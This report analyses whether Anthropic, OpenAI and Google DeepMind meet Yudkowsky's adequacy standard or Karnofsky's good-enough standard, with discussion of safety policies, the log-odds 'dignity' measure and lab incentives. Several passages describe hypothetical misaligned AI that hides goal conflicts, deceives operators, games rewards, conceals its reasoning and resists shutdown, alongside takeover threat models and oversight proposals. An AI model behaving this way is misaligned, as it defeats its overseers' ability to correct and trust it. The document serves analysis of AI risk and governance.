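# Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind judged by an adequacy standard and by a good-enough standard

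## The three labs and the question of how to judge them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All three have also warned that AI could do enormous damage, and each says it builds these systems partly so that their arrival goes well. In this report, "safety-motivated labs" means labs that state this motive, whether or not they live up to it. People who share their worry disagree about whether the labs deserve praise or blame, often for the same act.

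On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own rules for handling catastrophic risks, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Under an adequacy standard, a lab must do what the danger requires, however other companies behave. Dropping the pledge failed that standard, because a rival's haste does not make Anthropic's models safe. A good-enough standard judges conduct by whether it raises the chance of a good outcome, allowing for imperfect measures and luck. By that standard it may have been the right decision, because a company that pauses alone could let less careful ones take the lead.

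### What the labs build, and what they fear from it

The AI models discussed here are programs that developers train rather than write. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the program does well on vast amounts of text and on practice tasks, and they understand only part of the result. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so the systems that qualify change from year to year. When Anthropic wrote its first RSP in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. When it announced the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) noted that models could by then browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out long series of actions on their own.

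The most important fear for judging the labs is that a future model will be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and capable enough to take control from them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) points out that a chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a system much more competent than they are would be in the novice's position. If the system's goals conflicted with theirs, it could have reason to hide the conflict, to gather money, computing power or access, and to resist correction. By the time its overseers noticed, they might no longer be able to switch it off.

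A model that behaves well under very hard tests may have the goals its makers wanted, or it may only appear to. Anthropic wrote that such a result could mean either a very favourable situation or one of the worst. None of this is certain to happen, and Anthropic allowed in the same essay that its picture of rapid progress might be completely wrong and that its work on AI might have biased it.

### Why they say they build it anyway

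If the danger is this serious, the simplest response would be not to build the technology. Each lab has given reasons for building it anyway, though some labs argue for theirs much more fully than others.

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 to build general AI. One of its founders, Shane Legg, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* recalled the remark in 2014, when Google bought the company for about US$500 million and agreed as part of the deal to set up a safety and ethics review board. Legg also regularly raised the risks with job applicants. According to a TIME profile of Legg, conversations with him left Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, worried about her children's future.

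The company merged with another Google team in 2023 to become Google DeepMind, which describes its work on its website as building the next generation of AI "safely and responsibly". These statements express concern and good intentions, but they don't explain why building general AI would be safer than leaving it alone. Demis Hassabis, another founder, came closer to an argument in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he and the head of Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July he proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

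Three weeks later Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the unit, told staff in a memo that its mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" had not changed. He also called for "absolute intention and velocity" in the memo, which is quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

OpenAI made a more explicit case in its founding statement of December 2015. It wrote that human-level AI could bring benefits that are hard to fathom and damage that is equally hard to imagine (OpenAI, 2015). When such AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and OpenAI hoped to become that institution. It was then a non-profit with no need to earn a return. Its argument was that somebody trustworthy has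 to be at the front, and that a body without a profit motive is more likely to be trustworthy.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter turned this into a set of principles. It gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, since advocating policy and safety from outside would not be enough. It also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI added that, in its experience, its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

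OpenAI's description of its aims has changed over the years. In the copy of the founding statement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI hopes that AI will spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now omits "safely", and it is unclear when or why the word was removed. An early OpenAI web page gave the mission as building "safe AGI". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business. These changes in wording do not prove that OpenAI's conduct changed, but half of its 2015 argument was that it had no profit motive, and it now has one.

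Anthropic's *Core views* contains the fullest argument of the three. It argues that a lab that cares about safety must build its own large models. The company held that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that several promising safety methods work only on large models. It also held that researchers need to see how those methods hold up as models grow, and that if large models are very dangerous, the evidence will have to come from large models. Buying access to someone else's system would not be enough, on this argument, because the research involves examining and retraining a model's insides.

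Anthropic admitted in the same essay that research done for safety's sake may speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution may leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It responded by planning for three scenarios. If safety proves easy, Anthropic's work matters less and mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. If safety is hard but achievable, the research may avert a catastrophe. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic's job is to show this convincingly and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous systems from being built. Critics can also hold Anthropic to a demanding rule it set in the essay, which is to always act as if the last case might be the real one unless there is sufficient evidence against it.

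The argument makes a fair case that somebody who cares about safety should have access to frontier models. It does not establish how close to the frontier they have to be, or how much one more strong competitor speeds up everyone else.

That gap concerns the counterfactual baseline, meaning what would probably have happened had the lab acted differently or never existed. All the labs' justifications depend on some view of this baseline, which nobody can observe. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

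The choice of standard can change the verdict on a lab, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 18 per cent with a certain lab at work and would be 20 per cent without it. The lab meets a good-enough standard because it lowers the risk, but it fails an adequacy standard because an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe is still far too high. Now suppose instead that the lab's products have spurred its rivals on, so that the chance would have been 15 per cent without it. The lab then fails both standards, even though its safeguards are the same.

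The labs also helped create the baseline. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that stopping alone would change little because the other two would continue, but together the three make up much of the race that each describes as a given.

### Safety policies and capability thresholds

Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it planned to commit, in a way outsiders could check, to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) followed six months later. It was the first frontier safety policy, a lab's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Within months, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies with similar policies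 and trace the influence of these policies on laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Such a policy consists of if-then rules. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone with modest resources and expertise who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. The "then" in that case includes filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, limits on who may use the model, and better protection against theft of the model. A pause commitment adds the rule that training or release must stop if the safeguards are not ready.

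All this assumes that a lab can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, which has turned out to be harder than Anthropic expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In doubtful cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards. It conceded, though, that because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

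### Kept promises, better rivals and enough safety

Arguments about the labs often confuse three questions: whether a lab kept its word, whether it is better than its rivals, and whether it does enough. The change to the RSP raises all three, and the answers can differ.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought broken commitments important enough for a separate essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of his two on Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The LessWrong copy includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever trusted the RSP at all. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version at Anthropic, used a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to answer the complaint he expected. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if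 other developers did not make similar commitments, but he granted that readers could easily have taken the policy as binding. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's promise to stop and assist still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles. Altman (2026) does leave the promise out of *Our principles*. He instead expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But he does not say that the new text replaces the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June.

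Anthropic can look better when compared with its rivals. Its new policy introduced regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. Williams and Freund found that no other frontier company does this in a structured way. Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable. On this evidence, Anthropic was in some respects more open than the other labs, even though it had withdrawn a promise. But leading the field is weak evidence that a lab is safe, since the whole field may be falling short.

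Whether the measures are enough is the hardest thing to establish, but Anthropic's own 2026 policy provides some evidence that they are not. It separates what the company will do alone from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to manage the risks adequately, and the second list is more demanding. Williams and Freund concluded that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first, partly because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice. Their point about honesty is sensible, but that honesty does not reduce the risk they identified.

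The adequacy standard and the good-enough standard both address this last question, but the first measures "enough" against the danger itself and the second against what would have happened without the lab. A lab could be the most careful of the three and still fall short of that second baseline if, by joining the race, it made the other two hurry and so made the world more dangerous.

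## The adequacy standard

The demand that an AI lab do whatever the danger requires comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that spent many years looking for ways to make advanced AI safe. He applied the word "adequate" first to whole societies and then to individual AI projects.

### When societies get things right

*Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, considers when an outsider can reasonably conclude that the experts are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the thing modern civilisation does best is price the shares of large companies against one another over a few months. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates and pay them by results, and these employees soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who notices a mistake can make money by trading on it,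 and the trade corrects the price. Yudkowsky would therefore trust the market over his own opinion.

Yudkowsky trusted the Bank of Japan much less. He had come to believe from reading economists' blogs that it was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how he could know better than a board of professionals. Yudkowsky answered that only the bank controls Japan's money supply, that its governors earn no bonus when the economy does well, and that nobody outside can profit by correcting them. A mistake could therefore last for years even if many people had noticed it. Less than a month later the bank, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply, and the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3 per cent. One spell of growth is weak evidence for his view, and Yudkowsky concedes that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism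 before him.

The book ties adequacy to a price. If people have already taken every obvious chance to save ten thousand lives for a hundred thousand dollars, that part of society is adequate at saving lives for ten dollars each. People there may still be ignoring chances to save lives for a hundred dollars each.

One well-meaning person in the right place can sometimes fix a neglected problem. Yudkowsky imagines a field where researchers chase citations. If the funders care about doing good, a single altruistic researcher can get money for a neglected project. If the funders chase prestige, that researcher gets no money, and a single altruistic funder finds nobody to do the work. A careful AI lab may be in a similar position, since it needs both patient investors and rivals who will not overtake it.

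Before 2015, Yudkowsky recalls, plenty of people worked on making AI more capable and almost nobody worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. By his reasoning, that neglect did not show that useful work was impossible. He uses "civilizational adequacy" to mean how far people can rely on a society's institutions to do what a problem needs, and he thinks people cannot rely on them with AI. This standard is harder to meet than one that requires only taking every cheap chance to reduce a danger, because a society could do that and still fall to the danger if the remaining measures were expensive.

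### What an adequate AI project needs

Yudkowsky applied the word "adequacy" to AI projects in a 2017 document for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI's staff never produced a revision they were happy with, and in 2022 they published the draft nearly unedited as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

The requirements come from working backwards from the goal of survival, as MIRI did in a 2017 strategy that Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, quotes in the discussion below the essay. Humanity needs time to decide carefully what future it wants, so somebody has to end the period in which any new AI project might destroy the world. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for one project to build a limited, well-understood AGI first and use it to develop technology that would end the danger. That project would need a lead long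 enough to spend substantial time on safety, and it would have to be the kind of organisation that would use its lead that way.

In 2017, the adequacy standard did not rule out building frontier AI. An adequate project had to be ahead of the others, and the labs use a similar argument to justify being at the frontier. MIRI later lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, and by 2024 it put more hope in governments agreeing to halt frontier development (MIRI, 2024).

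Yudkowsky names six things the project must have:

- **Trustworthy command:** the people who control the AI, legally and in practice, understand the danger and will not misuse it.
- **Research closure:** the project can keep discoveries to itself when publishing them would help others build dangerous systems.
- **Operational security:** thieves, including foreign intelligence services, cannot take the code.
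- **Common good commitment:** leaders and staff credibly intend to benefit everyone, now and in the long run.
- **Alignment mindset:** everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard, and somebody able to invent new safety measures has the authority to see them through.
- **Resources:** the project has the money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

The researcher asked what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like. Yudkowsky replied that he tends to see only "adequate" and "not adequate", but he sketched a scale of token, improving, adequate and excellent, in which the first two levels count as inadequate.

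In operational security, a project reaches the token level if strangers cannot wander through the building. It reaches the improving level once it encrypts its work, has staff sign confidentiality agreements and could keep out an amateur thief. At the adequate level, even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed. Everyone on the project has been screened as if for a government security clearance, and the AI runs in a guarded room, on machines with no outside connection, rather than on a rented cloud service. Excellent security would be military-grade, but Yudkowsky doubted that a project should try for it, because an organisation that can provide such protection might also take control.

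Trustworthy command has an even lower bar for the token level, which a project meets if the people in charge neither oppose the idea of aligning AI nor want to give the finished system to everybody. Command is improving if a contract gives control of the technology to the researchers who understand alignment rather than to the board. It is adequate if every board member understands the danger and the board would accept that the technical leaders stand ready to erase the disks if it suddenly decided to release the AI. It is excellent if no government or other local authority could undo the safety measures. Yudkowsky knew of no way to move towards this last level without making matters worse.

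Yudkowsky also considered what happens when two projects join. If one screens its staff thoroughly and the other relies on confidentiality agreements, the combined project has some unscreened staff, and its security rates only as "improving". A thief needs just one way in, so the better half's precautions do not make up for the worse half's. Likewise, secrets get out if either group publishes them. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, that help could lower the safer project to OpenAI's level if it brought in OpenAI's people and systems.

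Some of these demands depend on a forecast. Yudkowsky expected that a project would have to spend at least a year with a system before it could align it well enough to end the danger. During that time, anybody with the code could make the system lethal by removing the safeguards and running it at full power, and he thought somebody would if the code leaked. If this forecast is right, guards in the server room are a modest precaution. If dangerous abilities arrive more gradually, or if defenders can keep up with whoever steals a model, a project could take fewer precautions.

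Yudkowsky gave his verdicts in 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit and Anthropic did not exist. He wrote that Elon Musk, a member of OpenAI's board, had apparently wanted in 2015 to publish even superhuman AI for anyone to use. If Musk could sway a majority of the board, he argued, OpenAI lacked trustworthy command even to a token degree. (Musk left the board in 2018.) Yudkowsky judged that OpenAI would have reached the token level of resources if it had been adequate in everything else, and that DeepMind, with its large and able staff, was the obvious candidate for the adequate level of resources. But he held that no project was suitable, or close to suitable, for a researcher who wanted to serve the common good. MIRI likewise wrote in its strategy that year that no existing project met all the conditions, though projects could come to meet them in various ways.

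These judgments show that a lab could be strong in one respect and still fail, and that good intentions covered only part of the list. They do not show that any of the three labs is inadequate today. When the document came out in 2022, Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leading figure at MIRI, also regarded their own past alignment research as a failure, because it was progressing too slowly for the time they thought was left.

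### Dignity and the success curve

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published the essay now known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people working on it should aim to help humanity "die with dignity". The title and the final answer played on the date, but he meant the argument seriously.

The argument uses what he calls the logistic success curve. Suppose alignment succeeds only if the quality of the work passes some threshold, and nobody knows exactly how good the work will be. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve as expected quality rises. Near the bottom, a lot of extra work hardly raises the chance. In the middle, the same work raises it a great deal, and near the top the curve flattens again. People who believe they are near the bottom may well give up, because nothing they do seems to matter.

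Yudkowsky's remedy was to measure progress in log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes how this conversion "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one. If the uncertainty about quality follows a logistic distribution, the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, and each unit of improvement adds the same amount to the log odds wherever the work starts. The dignity of an action is the amount by which it raises humanity's log odds of survival.

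Two improvements of one percentage point each show how much the starting point matters:

- From 1 to 2 per cent: ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −3.89 + 4.60, or about 0.70.
- From 50 to 51 per cent: ln(0.51/0.49) − ln(0.50/0.50), or about 0.04.

The first is worth nearly eighteen times as much dignity as the second. Yudkowsky counts in bits, and one bit is a doubling of the odds, or about 0.69 on this scale. Moving from 1 to 2 per cent is therefore worth about one bit. Seven one-bit contributions, if they were independent and added up, would raise a 1 per cent chance of survival to slightly better than even.

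A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival saves the same expected number of lives wherever it starts, even though it adds more to the log odds when the chance is near zero than when it is near 50 per cent. Log odds also rank the actions open to someone at a given moment in the same order as probability does, since they rise whenever the probability does. But averaging log odds over different possible outcomes can mislead. For example, one plan might give a certain 20 per cent chance of survival, while a gamble is equally likely to leave it at 45 per cent or at 1 per cent. The gamble gives a better overall chance, 23 per cent, but its average log odds are much worse, at −2.40 against −1.39. It is more sensible to work out the overall probability first and then convert it to log odds.

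Dignity can rank actions that all fall short. A lab that improves its security from "token" to "improving" fails Yudkowsky's test both before and after, yet the change may help. Dignity also ranks the invented labs in the previous section. The lab that cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 18 raised the log odds of survival by about 0.13. The lab that spurred on its rivals, so that the chance rose from 15 per cent to 18, lowered them by about 0.22.

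Yudkowsky's own examples are bleaker. He thought the work of Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, might at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a model could be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would go ahead anyway, because the warning was uncertain and their rivals were close behind. He still thought that having the warning was more dignified than never having looked. He also said DeepMind and Anthropic would deserve credit if both held back and Facebook's AI laboratory destroyed the world a year or so later.

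Yudkowsky thinks such credit matters even if everyone is expected to die, because a world set to fail with more dignity is better placed to use a miracle if one comes. He makes the same argument in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. By a miracle he means turning out to be wrong about something important in a way that makes the problem easier. A lab that has studied its models closely, or shown that it can stop, could then take advantage of his being wrong.

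Yudkowsky rejects plans that rely on a particular piece of luck, however. Some argue that they may as well assume their scheme will work, since everyone is dead otherwise. He replies that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption. A plan that needs three separate strokes of luck, each with a one-in-five chance, works less than 1% of the time.

The talk of dying put off some readers who accepted much of the rest. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but objects that the framing is demotivating and depressing. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. This objection concerns motivation and doesn't challenge the measure itself. Holden Karnofsky later raised a more fundamental objection, that humanity might survive without much dignity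 at all.

Yudkowsky's concept of dignity is closer to a good-enough standard than the six dimensions are, because it depends on a counterfactual baseline, as the labs' own justifications do. But positive dignity does not mean that a lab has done enough.

### Is the bar impossibly high?

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who compared real institutions with an ideal, found that they fell short and concluded that something else must be better. He thought they should compare real institutions with alternatives that could exist. Rejecting a real option because it falls short of an unattainable ideal is now usually called the nirvana fallacy.

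The adequacy standard seems open to this charge. No AI company has ever had everything on Yudkowsky's list, and perhaps none could. A defender of Anthropic might say that the only real choice is between a frontier with Anthropic and one without it, and that how far it falls short of an imaginary perfect lab is irrelevant.

Yudkowsky replies that the standard should be whatever solving the problem requires. A bridge that reaches four fifths of the way across a river is useless, even if the builders could afford nothing longer. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting catastrophe that he also published in 2022, he says he would accept a powerful and useful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not demand mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He thinks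 that even a significant chance of any survivors is too difficult to achieve at present.

He also doesn't think the task is impossible in principle. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Ordinary science would also succeed, given a century and unlimited retries. But in his view, the first serious failure with a sufficiently capable system kills everyone, so nobody learns from it. There is also little time, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the first one can.

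This refutes the charge that he wants an ideal outcome. But he does set a high bar for conduct, asking for screened staff, a board that understands alignment and a long lead over rivals, all for a modest chance of survival. Those demands make sense only if alignment has to work on the first critical try. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes this "one shot" view to Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher John Wentworth. It adds that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and the staff of the major labs do not share it. If developers can find and correct the important faults in weaker models, much less preparation might be enough. But Yudkowsky expects some of the worst faults, such as deliberate deception of the operators, to appear only once a system is dangerous.

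The charge applies more strongly to the advice people draw from the standard. Someone can correctly call every lab inadequate and still be wrong to conclude that no careful person should work at one. To support that conclusion, they would have to make the comparison Demsetz asked for, between the labs as they are and the labs as they would be if careful people stayed away. Yudkowsky's claim that there was no project to join does not settle that comparison. Defenders of the labs also have to compare the present frontier with its alternatives, and a frontier without Anthropic is only one of those.

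### The comparison with engineering

Other industries already hold dangerous technology to standards that do not depend on what competitors do. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) describes how engineers at factories and refineries manage the risk of equipment failure. They estimate the risks, investigate accidents and near misses, and plan maintenance years ahead. These practices have been a core part of manufacturing since shortly after the Second World War.

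The physicist and alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has compared this kind of work with AI development in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He once worked at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and instruments for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and the conditions in which it had to work. They also understood the device well enough to predict its behaviour, and checked those predictions against simulations and many physical tests. The measurements had to match the predictions even when the device passed the test. His colleagues' part of the probe worked the first time in the sun's atmosphere, where they could not test it beforehand.

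Byrnes was partly answering Joshua Achiam, whom he describes as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Achiam had written in 2021 that the field would succeed by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions, and he later called for hundreds of pages specifying how AI systems should behave. Byrnes thinks this cannot work directly for AGI. An engineer can state how much a bridge may sway, but nobody could have written down in 1994 what Jeff Bezos should do each day to build Amazon. An AGI able to found such a company would be valuable because nobody would have to tell it what to do. Byrnes still calls the engineers' practices the "bare minimum" for getting a new system to work the first time. He believes that the AI companies lack the ability and the culture to follow them, and mostly lack the desire. He refers readers to Yudkowsky's six dimensions for that judgment.

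Discussing Byrnes's essay, one reader pointed out that labs already write long specifications for models such as ChatGPT, and that people who trust current trends more than abstract arguments see little reason to expect this to stop working. Another suggested making narrow tasks highly reliable first. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a dry indoor track and still crash in cold rain. The evidence so far favours the specifications for today's models under ordinary conditions, but it is much weaker for systems that act alone in untested situations.

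AI developers can borrow only some safety practices from other industries. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on assurance for critical systems such as aircraft flight control, apply that experience to the labs' safety frameworks in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Flight control is better understood than AI. *High reliability orgs and AI companies* includes a warning that most lessons from aviation and medicine will not transfer, because checklists help where people already know what can go wrong. If a lab adopts burdensome procedures that do not fit its work, its staff may get used to ignoring them, which safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance. The lab could then have extensive safety paperwork and still not know whether its model was safe.

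## The good-enough standard

Holden Karnofsky thinks humanity could survive advanced AI even if almost nobody prepares for it as carefully as Yudkowsky asks. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He made his case in a March 2023 essay, *Success without dignity*, titled in response to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity".

The essay describes a future with what Karnofsky calls minimal dignity, in which the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow or gain influence after 2023 and make no very surprising discoveries. Even in that future, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent. This claim is modest and leaves out other disasters, such as people using AI to seize power, but it contradicts the view that humanity is stuck at the flat bottom of Yudkowsky's success curve, where extra work hardly helps. Karnofsky also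 thought the burden of proof lay with the pessimists, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and nobody should be certain of it without strong arguments.

### How luck might be enough

Karnofsky divides the problem in two. First, somebody has to build AI of roughly human ability that is safe to use, which he calls the initial alignment problem. Then the world has to stop anyone from releasing a system that could do irreversible damage, which he calls the deployment problem.

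For the first part, Karnofsky assumed that developers would keep training AI much as they did in 2023. They first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people judge the results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Karnofsky thought this would probably produce dangerous AI if nobody took precautions, but he saw four uncertainties that could make it safer or more dangerous.

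One factor is how accurate the rewards are. If a model can earn more by fooling its supervisors than by doing the work, training will teach it to fool them. Even accurate rewards may teach a model to seek reward by any means, rather than to do what its supervisors hope for. It also matters whether people approve each step or only the final outcome, since a model has more room to cheat during a long task that nobody watches. The last factor is whether capable AIs tend to form ambitious goals and pursue them without limit. Karnofsky did not think the methods of 2023 were clearly set up to produce such a "maximizer".

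Karnofsky also described precautions that might work without a new breakthrough. Developers could train some AIs as watchdogs that argue, as persuasively as they can, that other AIs are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. Developers could also search hard for situations where a model misbehaves and train the behaviour away. Finally, they could train a model on its own internal states, for example by penalising signs of dishonesty. That method might only teach the model to hide its thoughts, but he hoped hiding them would be too difficult for an AI of about human ability. He expected all three precautions to become less reliable as models grew more capable.

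Safe human-level AI would not end the danger, because somebody could still build a more advanced or more careless system. But the world would have far more labour for safety research. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2025 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that a few months might yield millions of person-years of work. As a hypothetical example, a million AIs working at ten times human speed for three months would do 2.5 million person-years of work.

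The same AIs could also speed up dangerous research. Karnofsky hopes that safety research would not have to keep pace for long, because one big success might be enough. The AIs might find an easy way to align much stronger systems. They might produce such clear evidence of danger that governments impose and enforce strict standards. Or they might get so good at finding and fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable AIs. Misaligned AIs would then be rare compared with aligned ones, and the aligned majority could help keep them rare.

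Karnofsky expects society to handle AI badly, with unreliable alignment methods, rules that companies can game, and reckless people even at the best labs. He compares these flawed protections to a bednet with gaping holes, which still keeps out some mosquitoes. Pointing out the holes does not show that the net is useless, still less that the sleeper will catch malaria. He thinks most successful ventures look like a mess from close up, and gives the eradication of smallpox as one example. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether AI safety is more like this bednet or like Yudkowsky's unfinished bridge, which is useless.

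The essay answers three reasons for thinking the picture hopeless:

- AI might leap so far ahead of its supervisors that they never get a period with safe, human-level systems. Karnofsky did expect very fast progress, perhaps with only months between human-level AI and something far more capable, but he thought months might be enough.
- Developers might find it very hard to reach even human level without giving a model ambitious aims of its own.
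- Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe despite a large aligned majority.

He found each of these plausible and put each below 50 per cent, but three such risks can still add up to a large one. If each has a 40 per cent chance of being true, they are independent, and any one of them is fatal, the chance that none is true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it falls to 12.5 per cent, still above the 10 per cent Karnofsky claimed. His answers are good enough for his modest conclusion, but they don't justify confidence that things will go well.

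By 2025 he had become more hopeful. 80,000 Hours summarised his view as roughly a 50% chance of a good result even if humanity stays reckless. In the same interview he rated humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10 and said the world was taking far more risk than it should. "Good enough" therefore doesn't mean he finds the risk acceptable.

### From the world's chances to a lab's conduct

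The world might survive the arrival of advanced AI even if the labs behave badly, just as a drunk driver may get home safely. Karnofsky's essay does not say that any of the labs behaves well. If anything, it makes a careful lab seem less necessary, because it describes how the world might manage with very little care. In a footnote, he gives working for an AI lab and speeding up AI as an example of something that risks making matters worse but might still be right.

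Karnofsky discussed success by "dumb luck" and working at a careful lab as separate topics in *How AI could take over the world*, a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said a successful and careful lab was one of four things the world needed, along with alignment research, standards with monitoring, and information security.

Using the essay as a standard for labs requires two further premises. A lab's presence must make things better than they would realistically be without it, and small improvements must add up to a better chance of survival. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended both premises in the 2025 interview.

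Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that he had joined the company that January without an announcement. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. According to Harvard's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, his main task is designing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He later defended the policy's 2026 revision.

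Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias completely legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money but did not expect anyone to take his word for it. This conflict of interest is a reason to look for support from people with no stake in the company, especially for the claim that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race. It does not make his arguments wrong, and he was more open about it than many people would be.

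#### Would the world be better off without the lab?

Karnofsky thinks too many AI developers don't want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the danger or because they are willing to accept it. He therefore rejects the common view that every AI company would like to slow down and hurries only because the others do, though he agrees that if this were true, racing would be wrong in the way littering is wrong. If Anthropic dropped out, he thinks the developers who don't want to slow down would be pleased to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Even if everyone who shares his worry stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slower pace but thinks the world would be worse off overall.

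He offered no measurements to support this forecast of other people's behaviour. Wiblin asked whether rivals might feel less pressure if one of perhaps five leading companies left the race. Karnofsky replied that most of the slowdown would come from having fewer people working on AI capabilities. His answer depends on the rivals' own speed staying nearly the same, an assumption that critics of the labs dispute.

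He then described what a frontier lab could do that outsiders could not. It could turn an idea for reducing risk into something cheap enough for competitors to copy. It could make responsible conduct an advantage in hiring, so that other companies had to improve to attract good staff. It could also tell the world how powerful models behave and how people use them.

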